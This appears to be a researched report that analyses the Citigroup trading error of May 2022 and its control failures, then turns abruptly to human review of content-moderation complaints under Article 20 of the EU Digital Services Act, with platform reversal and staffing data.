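The trader checked the size in only one field, which multiplied the units by the previous day's closing price. The price feed had failed, and the software used minus 1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked close enough to the expected figure, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

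At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 65 of them for hard blocks. It offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override. A final confirmation box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

### What each control stopped

| Step | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
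| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Order management system passed on | 291 | $196 billion |
| Algorithmic trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Later controls suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks applied to each order separately and rejected any worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. They produced 65 warnings for 58 orders, presumably because some orders exceeded both limits. Citigroup's algorithmic trading system then rejected seven more orders because data were missing or the market was closed for the holiday.

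The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads an order over the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. Citigroup did not intend this as a safety control, but it probably prevented a much larger loss, because by the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of what it had received.

Four further controls suspended orders while the algorithm was trading. One of them stopped sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that the control would have suspended more at the 5% limit.

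Automatic controls blocked about 94 percent of the basket by value, but the $24.6 billion that could still be traded was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The published figures differ slightly because the regulators counted at different steps. The PRA's summary uses the $196 billion that entered the algorithmic trading system. The FCA wrote in its press release that controls had blocked $255 billion and that $189 billion had gone to the algorithm. The $7 billion difference consists of orders that the system refused on arrival.

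Either of two missing hard blocks would have stopped the whole basket. One was a limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, most recently set at $4 billion, but the firm had never introduced one in London. The other was a limit on each order relative to the share's average daily trading volume. In London, Citigroup had a hard block at 95 percent of that volume for orders sent straight to the market, but not for orders sent through its algorithms.

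### Why 711 warnings did not work

The box displayed 18 warnings at a time, so reading them all meant going through 40 screens. At two seconds per warning, that would have taken about 24 minutes. Most warnings concerned individual orders worth more than $50 million or exceeding 30 percent of the share's average daily volume. The trader could override them all without scrolling down.

The warning about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful. It was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed had failed, it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader could still proceed even though the check had not been done. The algorithmic trading system was stricter and blocked some orders because data was missing.

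Traders on the desk, called Delta One, were also used to these boxes. In November 2020 one of them had closed a similar box and sent a basket with unintended price limits, and explained that such warnings appeared often because of problems with market data and prices. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody in its European cash equities business checked whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including in the order management system that Delta One used. They warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. Without such checks, managers had little way of knowing whether soft blocks ever changed a trader's decision, which is the fifth condition of control.

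Poor design only partly explains the error. The confirmation box showed one total, $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader could have cancelled the order but apparently didn't take in the number. People can easily get into the habit of clicking through a box that appears with every order and needs only one click.

### The people who were watching

Share prices began to fall almost immediately. Indices fell by about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden, and prices took about seven minutes to recover, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, which reproduces the exchange's account of its disciplinary decision. The exchange operator, Nasdaq Nordic, found that Citigroup was the largest seller and had triggered the fall, while the UK regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided" with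 it.

Sales of $1.4 billion briefly reduced the value of European shares by €300 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. The holiday had left the market with about a quarter less liquidity than usual. John Plassard, a director at the investment firm Mirabaud, put less blame on the mistake itself than on the other algorithms and automatic sell orders that the first sales set off. Nasdaq Stockholm could halt individual shares after sharp moves, but these halts did not prevent the index from falling.

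Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the error. The Algorithmic Service Desk monitored the firm's own traders' orders. It had been one person short for a year, and its staff were on leave that morning, so at 8:48 it handed the job to a desk that normally monitored outside clients' orders. Eight minutes later, the monitoring screen displayed 284 alerts within six seconds, each for an order worth more than $25 million. Staff could have seen that all the orders came from one trader, but the covering desk told nobody. While prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

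A separate risk team watched for disorderly trading across the firm, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. At 9:31 the team e-mailed the covering desk, which did not reply, and the team followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had long since stopped the sale. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly, expecting the desk to have about $1.1 billion of exposure to a rise in share prices. Instead, it had an $800 million position in the opposite direction, which was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order management system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it.

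The same person therefore made the mistake, dismissed the warnings and ended the sale. If the trader had not looked at the risk screen, the algorithm might well have continued until at least 9:31. At that morning's average rate of about $100 million a minute, it would have sold another $2 billion. This is good evidence for giving people the power to stop an algorithm, but weaker evidence for Citigroup's monitoring, because the trader noticed the error while checking something else.

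Citigroup had registered a head of trading who no longer held the job, and Nasdaq Nordic needed several calls and messages to find someone who could explain what had happened. Citigroup, which lost $48 million, applied to have the trades cancelled about four hours after the crash. Fortune (2022) reported that Nasdaq Stockholm had already seen no reason to cancel them, because a market participant had caused the fall and the exchange's systems had worked normally.

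### Four years of warnings, then the fines

The PRA had been criticising Citigroup's controls since 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to firms across the market about the importance of automatic preventive controls, including hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup assessed itself against the letter and found weaknesses under all 11 of the PRA's headings. In November 2021 the PRA told the firm that its controls still fell short and ordered an outside review of its high-frequency trading systems. It sent further criticism on 31 January 2022, three months before the crash.

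The PRA acknowledged that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, and had kept the regulator informed. But the warnings, as the PRA describes them, were about preventive controls in general and did not identify the missing limit on baskets in London.

Citigroup acted faster after the crash. Three days later, it cut the limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. Within 11 days it had added the two missing hard blocks, with the basket limit at $4 billion, as in New York. It also returned the price control to 5 percent.

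In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London company £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The same month, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German company €12.975 million. BaFin's *Announcement Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) states that the company lacked effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders. A Reuters report carried by Zawya linked the fine to the May 2022 error. The amount equals the highest administrative fine of 2024 in ESMA's *Enforcement Snapshot 2024* (2025), which covers national regulators' action under selected EU laws.

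The British and German fines totaled about $92 million, nearly twice Citigroup's trading loss, whereas Knight Capital's fine was a small fraction of its loss. The Stockholm and Helsinki exchanges also imposed smaller fines of SEK 6 million and €350,000.

All these penalties fell on Citigroup companies. The disciplinary committee in Helsinki reasoned that typing errors happen easily and that a firm's controls should stop them. In its view, a system that let one trader bypass several warnings in a row was inadequate. The regulators called the trader's mistake the immediate cause but did not treat the trader as a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

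### What ESMA expects of blocks

The review of pre-trade controls that ESMA coordinated after the crash also covered firms' use of hard and soft blocks. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA does not regard a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, whatever the firm calls it. Traders should not be able to change the limit themselves or get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Even another person's consent is not enough without a thorough review of the limit.

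Soft blocks should require active input from the trader, such as retyping the order details. They should also be visible to monitoring staff, especially when an order sets off several at once. This would have helped at Citigroup, where more than 600 soft warnings should have prompted anyone on the monitoring team to call the trader.

Typing the order again might not have helped, because a trader who has confused two fields may put 58 million in the wrong one a second time. A better check would require the trader to enter the intended total in dollars, which the software would compare with the order. The trader would have typed $58 million, and the system could have blocked the order until someone explained the difference. Requiring this on every order would soon turn it into another habit, so a firm would have to reserve it for unusually large ones.

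### Who decides once the trader cannot

In May 2022 the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A hard block on the basket would have stopped the mistake without overruling the trader's decision, and blocking such mistakes takes no useful authority away from traders.

A limit can also block an order the trader intends to place. If prices are falling and a trader wants to sell $5 billion of shares to protect the firm from a larger loss, a $4 billion limit stops the order. While the loss grows, the trader has to find people in risk management who can approve an exception. The limit has moved authority from the trader to the people who set it and those who can suspend it. They may judge more calmly than the trader but know less about the market at that moment.

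ESMA wants risk management and compliance staff involved in hard limits, but it allows firms to leave soft limits to the trading desk or even to individual traders, provided they receive training. This division seems sensible because hard limits exist to stop orders that hardly anyone would place on purpose, while judgment is more useful for orders below those limits.

Citigroup's committee did not effectively control the maximum value of a quote in a system that sent price quotes to clients. Traders changed this limit about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the committee approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it.

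A hard block can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some duplicate checks in the software that sends orders to exchanges, and a bug also disabled a control against repeated orders. In May the software sent more than a million orders for one share in about half an hour. The exchange noticed first, and Citigroup's staff then cancelled the parent order by hand.

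Hard limits also have to be high enough to allow genuine trades, so large mistakes can still fall below them. Under the $4 billion limit, a trader could still mistakenly sell a basket worth $3 billion, more than 50 times what the trader meant to sell in May 2022 and twice what the algorithm sold. Stopping that order could again depend on whether someone reads a warning.

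## The right to human review of a moderation complaint under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act

In content moderation, software usually acts first, and a person may become involved only after the user objects. Article 20 of the DSA gives users in the EU a right to object and forbids platforms from deciding the resulting complaints by automated means alone. It is less clear whether a member of staff must review each complaint or whether qualified staff may supervise software that decides most of them. No court appears to have ruled on this as of early December 2026.

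### The six paragraphs of Article 20

Article 20(1), as reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, covers decisions on removing or hiding a post, suspending or ending a service, suspending or closing an account, and restricting a user's ability to earn money from posts. Users can complain electronically and free of charge. So can a person or organisation that reported a post, including when the platform left it up.

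An author can complain under Article 20 only if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal or in breach of its terms. If a post reaches few people only because the recommendation software predicts little interest in it, its author has no right to complain under this article.

Users have at least six months to complain. Under paragraph 2, the period starts on the day the platform informs them of its decision, so it does not start if the platform hides a post without telling the author. Paragraph 3 requires a complaint system that is easy to use and lets people submit precise complaints with supporting material.

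Paragraph 4 requires the platform to handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way. It must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think that the content is neither illegal nor against the terms, that the user's conduct does not warrant the measure, or that the platform was wrong not to act on a reported post. The right is limited because the platform writes the terms. If a platform bans all pictures of weapons, a museum that posts a picture of a medieval sword has a weak claim. However, another article of the DSA requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms.

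Paragraph 5 requires the platform to send the user a reasoned decision and mention the other ways to seek redress. Under paragraph 6, the platform must make these decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not rely solely on automation.

The DSA exempts micro and small enterprises from Article 20's requirements. After giving a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones.

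### One photograph, from removal to outside review

Suppose a historian posts a 1941 photograph of a swastika flag on her town hall, and Facebook's software removes it as a hateful symbol. Article 17 requires Facebook to send her a statement of reasons. If the statement refers only generally to Facebook's standards, she has to guess what to dispute. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta was blocking the accounts of organisations and individuals without giving clear reasons.

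The historian can complain under Article 20 until at least 2 September. She writes that the photograph comes from the town archive and illustrates an article about the occupation. If Facebook's rules allow such symbols in historical material, Facebook must restore the post. If it refuses, it must give reasons. Article 17 requires the platform to disclose any use of automation in the original decision, but Article 20(5) does not require this for the answer to a complaint, so she may never find out whether a person read hers.

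If Facebook rejects a user's complaint or never deals with it, the user can take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21 or complain to their national regulator under Article 53, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Gebruikershandleiding voor de digitaledienstenverordening* (2026), a Dutch user guide. The user can also go to the independent body without complaining to Facebook first.

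Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies, and covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. In the year to March 2026 it accepted disputes about posts that a platform had removed within the previous six months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The historian's two deadlines would therefore end at about the same time. If she waited until late August to complain to Facebook, her chance of an outside review could expire before Facebook replied.

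Hughes (2026), the centre's chief executive, calls the Article 21 right revolutionary in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, partly because the bodies must be impartial and must charge users nothing or only a nominal fee. He told Tech Policy Press in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* that the centre applies each platform's own policies and takes account of international human rights standards. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, although the first draft of the DSA, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), would have made them binding. Eder, Russo and colleagues find in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the system already provides value, but that the platforms' limited participation and the poor exchange of information hold it back.

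Only Facebook can restore the photograph, unless a court orders it to. The outside reviewer may have more time and independence than Facebook's staff but can't restore the photograph. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who, if anyone, reviews the complaint inside Facebook.

### Whether a person must look at each complaint

Griffin and Stallman argue on Verfassungsblog that Article 20 does not require a person to review every complaint. They point to the word "supervision", which seems to allow people to oversee the process without examining each complaint. They also rely on Recital 58 in the DSA's preamble, under which complaint systems "are subject to human review where automated means are used". That phrase refers to the systems, not the complaints.

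This is a fair reading of the recital, but paragraph 6 is worded differently. It applies to "the decisions, referred to in paragraph 5", which are the reasoned decisions that a platform sends to complainants. A platform makes one such decision for each complaint it answers, so the natural reading is that none of them may be solely automated. EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override it.

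The word "supervision" is better evidence for Griffin and Stallman, because lawmakers who wanted a person to take every decision could have required qualified staff to take it. A senior doctor who supervises junior doctors does not examine every patient, but a junior doctor still sees each one. When software handles complaints, supervision alone could leave a complaint that no person has read, which the ban on solely automated decisions appears to rule out.

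The drafting history gives some support both to the reading that staff must review complaints themselves and to the reading that they need only supervise the system. The European Commission proposed only the ban on solely automated decisions, and the European Parliament and the Council added the reference to qualified staff. They also extended the right to complain to cover hidden posts, lost income and posts left up, and required platforms to give reasons. It would be odd if they had strengthened the article in these ways but weakened the human role by letting staff supervise the system instead. But the longer list of decisions would bring many more complaints, and they may have settled for supervision for that reason. They also made the outside bodies' decisions non-binding, so not every change favoured users.

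The DSA does not specify what contesting a decision is meant to achieve. Griffin and Stallman stress accuracy and clear explanations, and think a small, well-trained team could provide both better than many hurried moderators. They add that human reviewers could not keep up with the volume, since YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that even the removals users appeal would be too many for any practical workforce.

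The argument that there are too many cases for people to review is weaker for complaints than for first decisions. Pingen (2026) notes in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested about 165 million decisions in two years. That is about 226,000 a day across all platforms in the EU. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,350 eight-hour shifts a day. Griffin and Stallman put the number of moderators at Facebook alone at 15,000 worldwide. Reading every complaint would be expensive but apparently possible, though complaints come in many languages and a simpler complaint form would attract more of them.

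If the purpose is to protect the individual user, supervising the system may come too late, since improving the software next year would not restore the historian's photograph. But a strict duty to open every file could harm users too, because paragraph 6 also covers decisions in their favour. If a software fault removed 40,000 harmless posts and every affected user complained, reviewing the posts one by one would delay the correction that paragraph 4 requires. A policy expert who identifies the fault and orders the platform to restore all 40,000 has made a human decision about each of them.

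Paragraph 6 therefore probably requires a person to contribute to every outcome, either by considering the complaint or by deciding a group of complaints with the same relevant facts. Software can do the rest. This reading requires more human involvement than Griffin and Stallman think the article does, but it doesn't require a person to rehear each complaint in full.

They would still let most users who lose all access to a platform appeal to a person, but paragraph 6 treats a closed account the same as a hidden comment. A court could find a distinction between them in paragraph 4, since handling a complaint diligently may take more effort when the user has more to lose.

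### Stronger words in copyright law and the GDPR

EU lawmakers have required human involvement in automated decisions before, in different words.

| Provision | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Decisions on complaints about moderation | Supervision by qualified staff, and no solely automated decisions |
| DSA, Recital 58 (not binding) | Complaint systems that use automated means | Human review |
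| Copyright directive, Article 17(9) | Decisions to block or remove uploads | Human review |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A prohibition, with exceptions |

The copyright directive of 2019 makes services such as YouTube responsible for copyrighted material that their users upload. Many services use filters that compare each upload with files from rights holders, and a filter can block a parody or a quotation that the law allows. Article 17(9) requires a complaint procedure for such cases and makes decisions to block or remove an upload "subject to human review".

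The directive thus applies the same phrase to decisions that Recital 58 of the DSA applies to systems. This supports Griffin and Stallman's reading, because lawmakers evidently knew how to require human review of a decision and chose other words in 2022. The contrast would be stronger evidence if EU law used these terms consistently, but a 2021 regulation on terrorist content calls for "human oversight and verification", which matches neither the directive nor the DSA.

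Poland asked the Court of Justice of the EU to strike down parts of Article 17 of the Copyright Directive because filters could block lawful speech. The court upheld the article in April 2022, relying on human review of complaints as one of the safeguards for users whose lawful uploads were blocked. The judgment supports reviewing individual complaints, since checking the filter as a whole does not help someone whose parody stays blocked. But the court did not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint or what the reviewer must see.

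Article 22 of the GDPR applies to fewer moderation decisions than Article 20 of the DSA. It protects only individuals, and only against decisions with significant effects. Closing the account through which someone earns a living would probably qualify, but hiding a single comment usually would not. Article 20 covers both decisions, and organisations can use it too.

The leading ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise companies could avoid Article 22 by having one company produce the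 score and another act on it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it.

The same reasoning could apply to a moderator who nearly always follows the software. The software's output would then be the real decision, even with the moderator's approval. The DSA also uses the word "solely", so a court might apply this reasoning to Article 20. It would have to extend the reasoning, however, because the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company passed to another and did not settle how much review makes a decision human. Guidance from the EU's privacy regulators goes further. It requires more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

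In a later case, an Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract at about €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit too poor. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If Article 22 of the GDPR covers a moderation decision, the user could ask for a similar explanation, which may reveal more than the platform's standard reasons.

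The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. If the DSA counts as a law that authorises automated moderation, Article 20 is one of those safeguards, and how much it protects users depends on what paragraph 6 means.

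### Three ways to put a person in the process

Platforms could claim to meet paragraph 6 with very different arrangements.

A moderator who spends ten seconds on each complaint and sees only the machine's verdict could process 2,880 complaints in an eight-hour shift. In the historian's case, the screen shows "hateful symbol, 97 percent" and two buttons. The moderator sees neither the photograph nor her explanation, and so has no basis for disagreeing. This satisfies the most literal version of individual review, because a person has handled the complaint, but the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the decision is still automated. Griffin and Stallman also object to this sort of cursory check. On their reading, the moderator adds nothing, and the platform would need qualified staff elsewhere to supervise the system properly.

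When a language model drafts the answer for a person to approve, the moderator sees the photograph, the complaint and a proposed reply, and has perhaps two minutes to review them. This seems lawful on both readings if the moderator can reject the draft and has time to consider the complaint. The danger is automation bias, because a language model can write plausible reasons for either outcome. The moderator may end up checking whether the reply sounds reasonable, which is easier than deciding whether the photograph breaks the rules.

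The platform could ask the moderator to choose an outcome before showing the draft. It could also insert drafts it knows are wrong, as the EDPS recommends for oversight of automated decisions, and count how many the moderator catches. If moderators approve nearly all of the wrong drafts, the model decides the complaints in practice. Even a careful moderator may give the historian reasons that are not the moderator's own, since the model wrote the explanation and the moderator only agreed with the result.

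In one arrangement, software decides all the complaints and qualified staff check one in a hundred to find faults in the software. If a platform receives 100,000 complaints a month and the software decides 5 percent of them wrongly, the staff check 1,000 and find about 50 of the 5,000 errors. If they see from those 50 that the software cannot recognise historical photographs, they can correct it and reopen similar complaints, but errors outside the sample that follow no pattern remain.

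Griffin and Stallman would accept a well-designed version of this for most decisions, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 6, which bans solely automated decisions. For 99 complaints out of 100, nobody considered the complaint or any group it belonged to. Griffin and Stallman observe that all moderation systems combine people and machines, because engineers design the software and train it on human decisions. If that were enough to satisfy paragraph 6, no decision would ever be solely automated and the ban would have no effect.

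A platform could combine the arrangements by letting software restore posts in groups that staff have approved and having a person read every complaint the software proposes to reject. Staff would then spend their time on the users who stand to lose. People who report posts would need the same treatment, since restoring a post can mean rejecting their complaint.

### What courts and regulators had said by December 2026

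Courts have begun to apply the DSA's moderation rules, but to steps that come before the review of a complaint. Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and doctoral student, criticised the European Commission on X in October 2023, and X then hid his account from search suggestions without telling him. He represented himself in a small claims case against X. In July 2024, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) held that X had broken its contract with him and breached Articles 12 and 17 of the DSA. According to Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, X had failed to designate a contact point for users and had not told him about the restriction. The ruling did not concern human review, but it matters for Article 20 because users cannot complain about a restriction they do not know about.

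It remains unclear whether users elsewhere can rely on the DSA in court. EU Law Analysis (2026) noted in February that case law had not yet clarified whether individuals can sue the largest platforms for breaching the DSA while the Commission enforces it. If they cannot, a user who suspects that software alone rejected a complaint would need a regulator to investigate.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has come closest to addressing this issue in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, published for comment in September 2025. Under the draft, removing content or suspending an account may be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR*. The Board also warns that even a small error rate on very large platforms can affect tens of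 thousands of users, a concern that the digital rights network EDRi (2025) welcomed. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025), describes the DSA as requiring staff to review complaints.

That description favours the reading that a person looks at each complaint, but it is a brief paraphrase and does not address the word "supervision". Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025* lists 17 September 2026 as the date of the final version. The board's guidelines do not bind courts, and the board does not enforce the DSA.

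The Commission does enforce the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and its case against Meta concerned Article 20. In October 2025 it criticised Meta for giving users no way to attach documents to a complaint, for instance to prove that a Facebook page was theirs. Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to introduce them. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, as The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reported.

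These commitments give a reviewer more information, which the historian's complaint would need. They mainly serve paragraph 3, on well-supported complaints, and the published terms do not address paragraph 6. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission told the news site netzpolitik.org that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the relevant rules. The Commission could open a new case, but it had none under way on Meta's moderation or complaint procedures. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the files that users attach and what part automation will play.

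## What happens to complaints in practice

Platforms often reverse their own decisions when users complain. In the second half of 2025, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and at least partly reversed the original decision in 39 percent of them (17.7 million). Maynard calculated this in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* from the companies' transparency reports, the first to follow the European Commission's standard format. The Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) implies a lower rate of about 30 percent for the DSA's first two years.

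Google Search may explain part of the gap. It reported 17.8 million complaints for the half-year but no outcomes, so Maynard left it out of the rate. Adding those complaints to the total would lower the rate from 39 percent to 28 percent.

The table combines Maynard's complaint figures with decision counts that Trujillo and colleagues collected from the same reports. It includes only decisions that platforms made on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which make up nearly all of the total. Facebook and Instagram share a row because Meta uses the same moderators for both.

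| Second half of 2025 | Decisions | Complaints | Share of complaints reversed | Complaints per 1,000 decisions | Reversals per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 46% | 60 | 28 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 227.7 million | 15.3 million | 36% | 67 | 24 |
| YouTube, including advertisements | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 12% | 7 | 0.8 |

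Platforms define complaints differently and impose different penalties. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a report by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, compared the penalties. Facebook and Instagram typically suspend accounts, YouTube removes the content in 89 percent of its decisions, and TikTok most often limits who can see a post. Someone who has lost an account is more likely to notice, and has more reason to complain, than someone whose video reached fewer people.

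YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its first decisions are better, that it rejects complaints too readily, or that it receives many hopeless ones. It issued 1.5 million suspensions to users for manifestly unfounded complaints, more than one for every five complaints it received. All the other very large platforms together issued fewer than 140,000.

### TikTok's figures from decision to reversal

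TikTok restricted content or accounts 258.7 million times on its own initiative in the half-year. Users filed 15.4 million complaints, about six for every 100 decisions. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the contested decisions, which is about 7.1 million, or 2.8 percent of all its decisions.

These percentages are approximate. Users have at least six months to complain, so some complaints concerned decisions from the first half of the year. Others came from people who had reported a post that TikTok left up, and the count of restrictions does not include those decisions. TikTok also sent only 169.2 million of the restrictions to the Commission's public database. Measured against that smaller number, users challenged 9 percent of decisions and TikTok reversed 4 percent.

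TikTok reported a much lower error rate for its software, stating that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. An error rate of 2.4 percent across all 258.7 million decisions would mean about 6.2 million mistakes, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions TikTok reversed. The two figures may cover different sets of decisions, and TikTok did not explain in its statement who confirmed the decisions or how.

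### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The reversal rate, which Maynard calls the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate", measures errors only among the decisions that users contested. A spammer who loses a thousand fake accounts will probably not appeal each removal, while a shop owner who loses her only account almost certainly will. Wrong decisions are therefore likely to be more common among contested decisions than among decisions as a whole.

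The reports do not include the share of wrongly treated users who complained, so the number of wrong decisions can't be calculated from them. TikTok had about 60 complaints and 28 reversals per 1,000 decisions. Suppose those reversals covered every justified complaint. If half of the wrongly treated users complained, 56 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, but if only one in ten complained, 280 were wrong.

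A platform can reverse a decision that was correct when it was made. Google Shopping reversed 90 percent of contested decisions and the clothing retailer SHEIN reversed 94 percent, but some of their sellers may have corrected a faulty listing before they complained.

Changes in complaint and overturn rates may be more useful than their levels, because a sudden rise can reveal a faulty filter even if nobody knows the true number of errors. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, the company's engineers re-examine an automated rule when its complaint or overturn rate changes significantly.

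### Whether a person looked

TikTok's 7.1 million reversals show that complaining often changes the outcome, which gives users some power over the platform. But software could have made the second decision as well as the first, for instance if the platform ran a slower, more accurate model on contested posts and restored those that passed. Article 20 forbids decisions by automated means alone, but outsiders cannot tell from any of these figures whether a person looked at a complaint.

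Platforms use the public database to report their original restrictions, but not their answers to complaints. Even on the restrictions, their database entries conflict with their transparency reports. Pinterest labelled 99 percent of its entries as partly automated, but said in its transparency report that automation alone made a very high share of its decisions. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms prepare the entries and reports through partly separate processes.

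Maynard's comparison leaves out the median time platforms take to decide complaints, which the DSA also requires them to report. That figure would measure how long users wait, and a complaint that waits nine days can still get only ten seconds of a reviewer's attention. The DSA does not require platforms to publish how long reviewers spend on each case.

Staff numbers at least indicate whether human review is possible. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, 64 more than in the previous half-year, according to Social Media Today. It therefore had 3,674 in the second half of 2025. If each of those 3,674 had worked 125 eight-hour days and only answered complaints, they would have had about 14 minutes per complaint.

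TikTok's moderators also had other work. About 9 percent of the company's database entries were not fully automated. If that share applied to all its decisions, moderators also took part in some 23 million first decisions. That would cut the average time per case to less than six minutes, and the time they spent examining posts they left up would reduce it further. TikTok apparently had enough people to consider every complaint briefly, but this does not show that they did.

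An average also doesn't show the large differences between languages. The Danish centre found that none of the eight social networks it studied had moderators for all 24 official EU languages.

| Platform | Moderators by language |
|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 2,961 Spanish, 1,923 Portuguese, 3 Estonian, 2 Latvian, 1 Maltese |
| TikTok | 11 Danish, down from 27 in 2023 |
| LinkedIn, X and Pinterest | No Danish |
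| YouTube | 6,024 whom it did not assign to any language |

Meta's large Spanish and Portuguese teams also moderate content from outside the EU, so their size overstates the capacity available to European users. A single Maltese speaker cannot cover nights, weekends and holidays. Complaints in Maltese must sometimes wait or go to a reviewer who relies on machine translation. That reviewer can restore a post but may not be competent to judge it, because they may miss an insult or a joke.

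### Working conditions and replacement by software

The largest platforms must describe the training and support they give moderators, but these descriptions do not show whether a moderator can apply a rule under pressure. The work can also cause lasting harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that viewing violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health. Exhausted or distressed moderators may well follow the software's suggestions more readily, but the transparency reports contain no data to test this.

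Platforms have since reduced the number of people involved. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and had cut the team by 41 percent by the first half of 2026. In July 2025, moderators in its Berlin office went on strike over a plan to dismiss about 150 of them. Their union, ver.di, said AI and outside contractors would take over the work. Meta began shifting from outside moderation firms to AI systems in March 2026.

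Software made 93.8 percent of TikTok's removals without human review in the second half of 2025 and 94.1 percent in the first half of 2026. TikTok's EU team grew slightly between those periods. TikTok's published staff total does not separate people who answer complaints from those who review posts for the first time, so the earlier cuts may have fallen on either group. If they fell evenly, fewer people would now be available to consider each complaint.

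### What outside reviewers found

Appeals Centre Europe provides the best evidence of how platforms' decisions fare under independent review. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and contained enough information. It decided about 10,300 in that period, taking 65 days on average.

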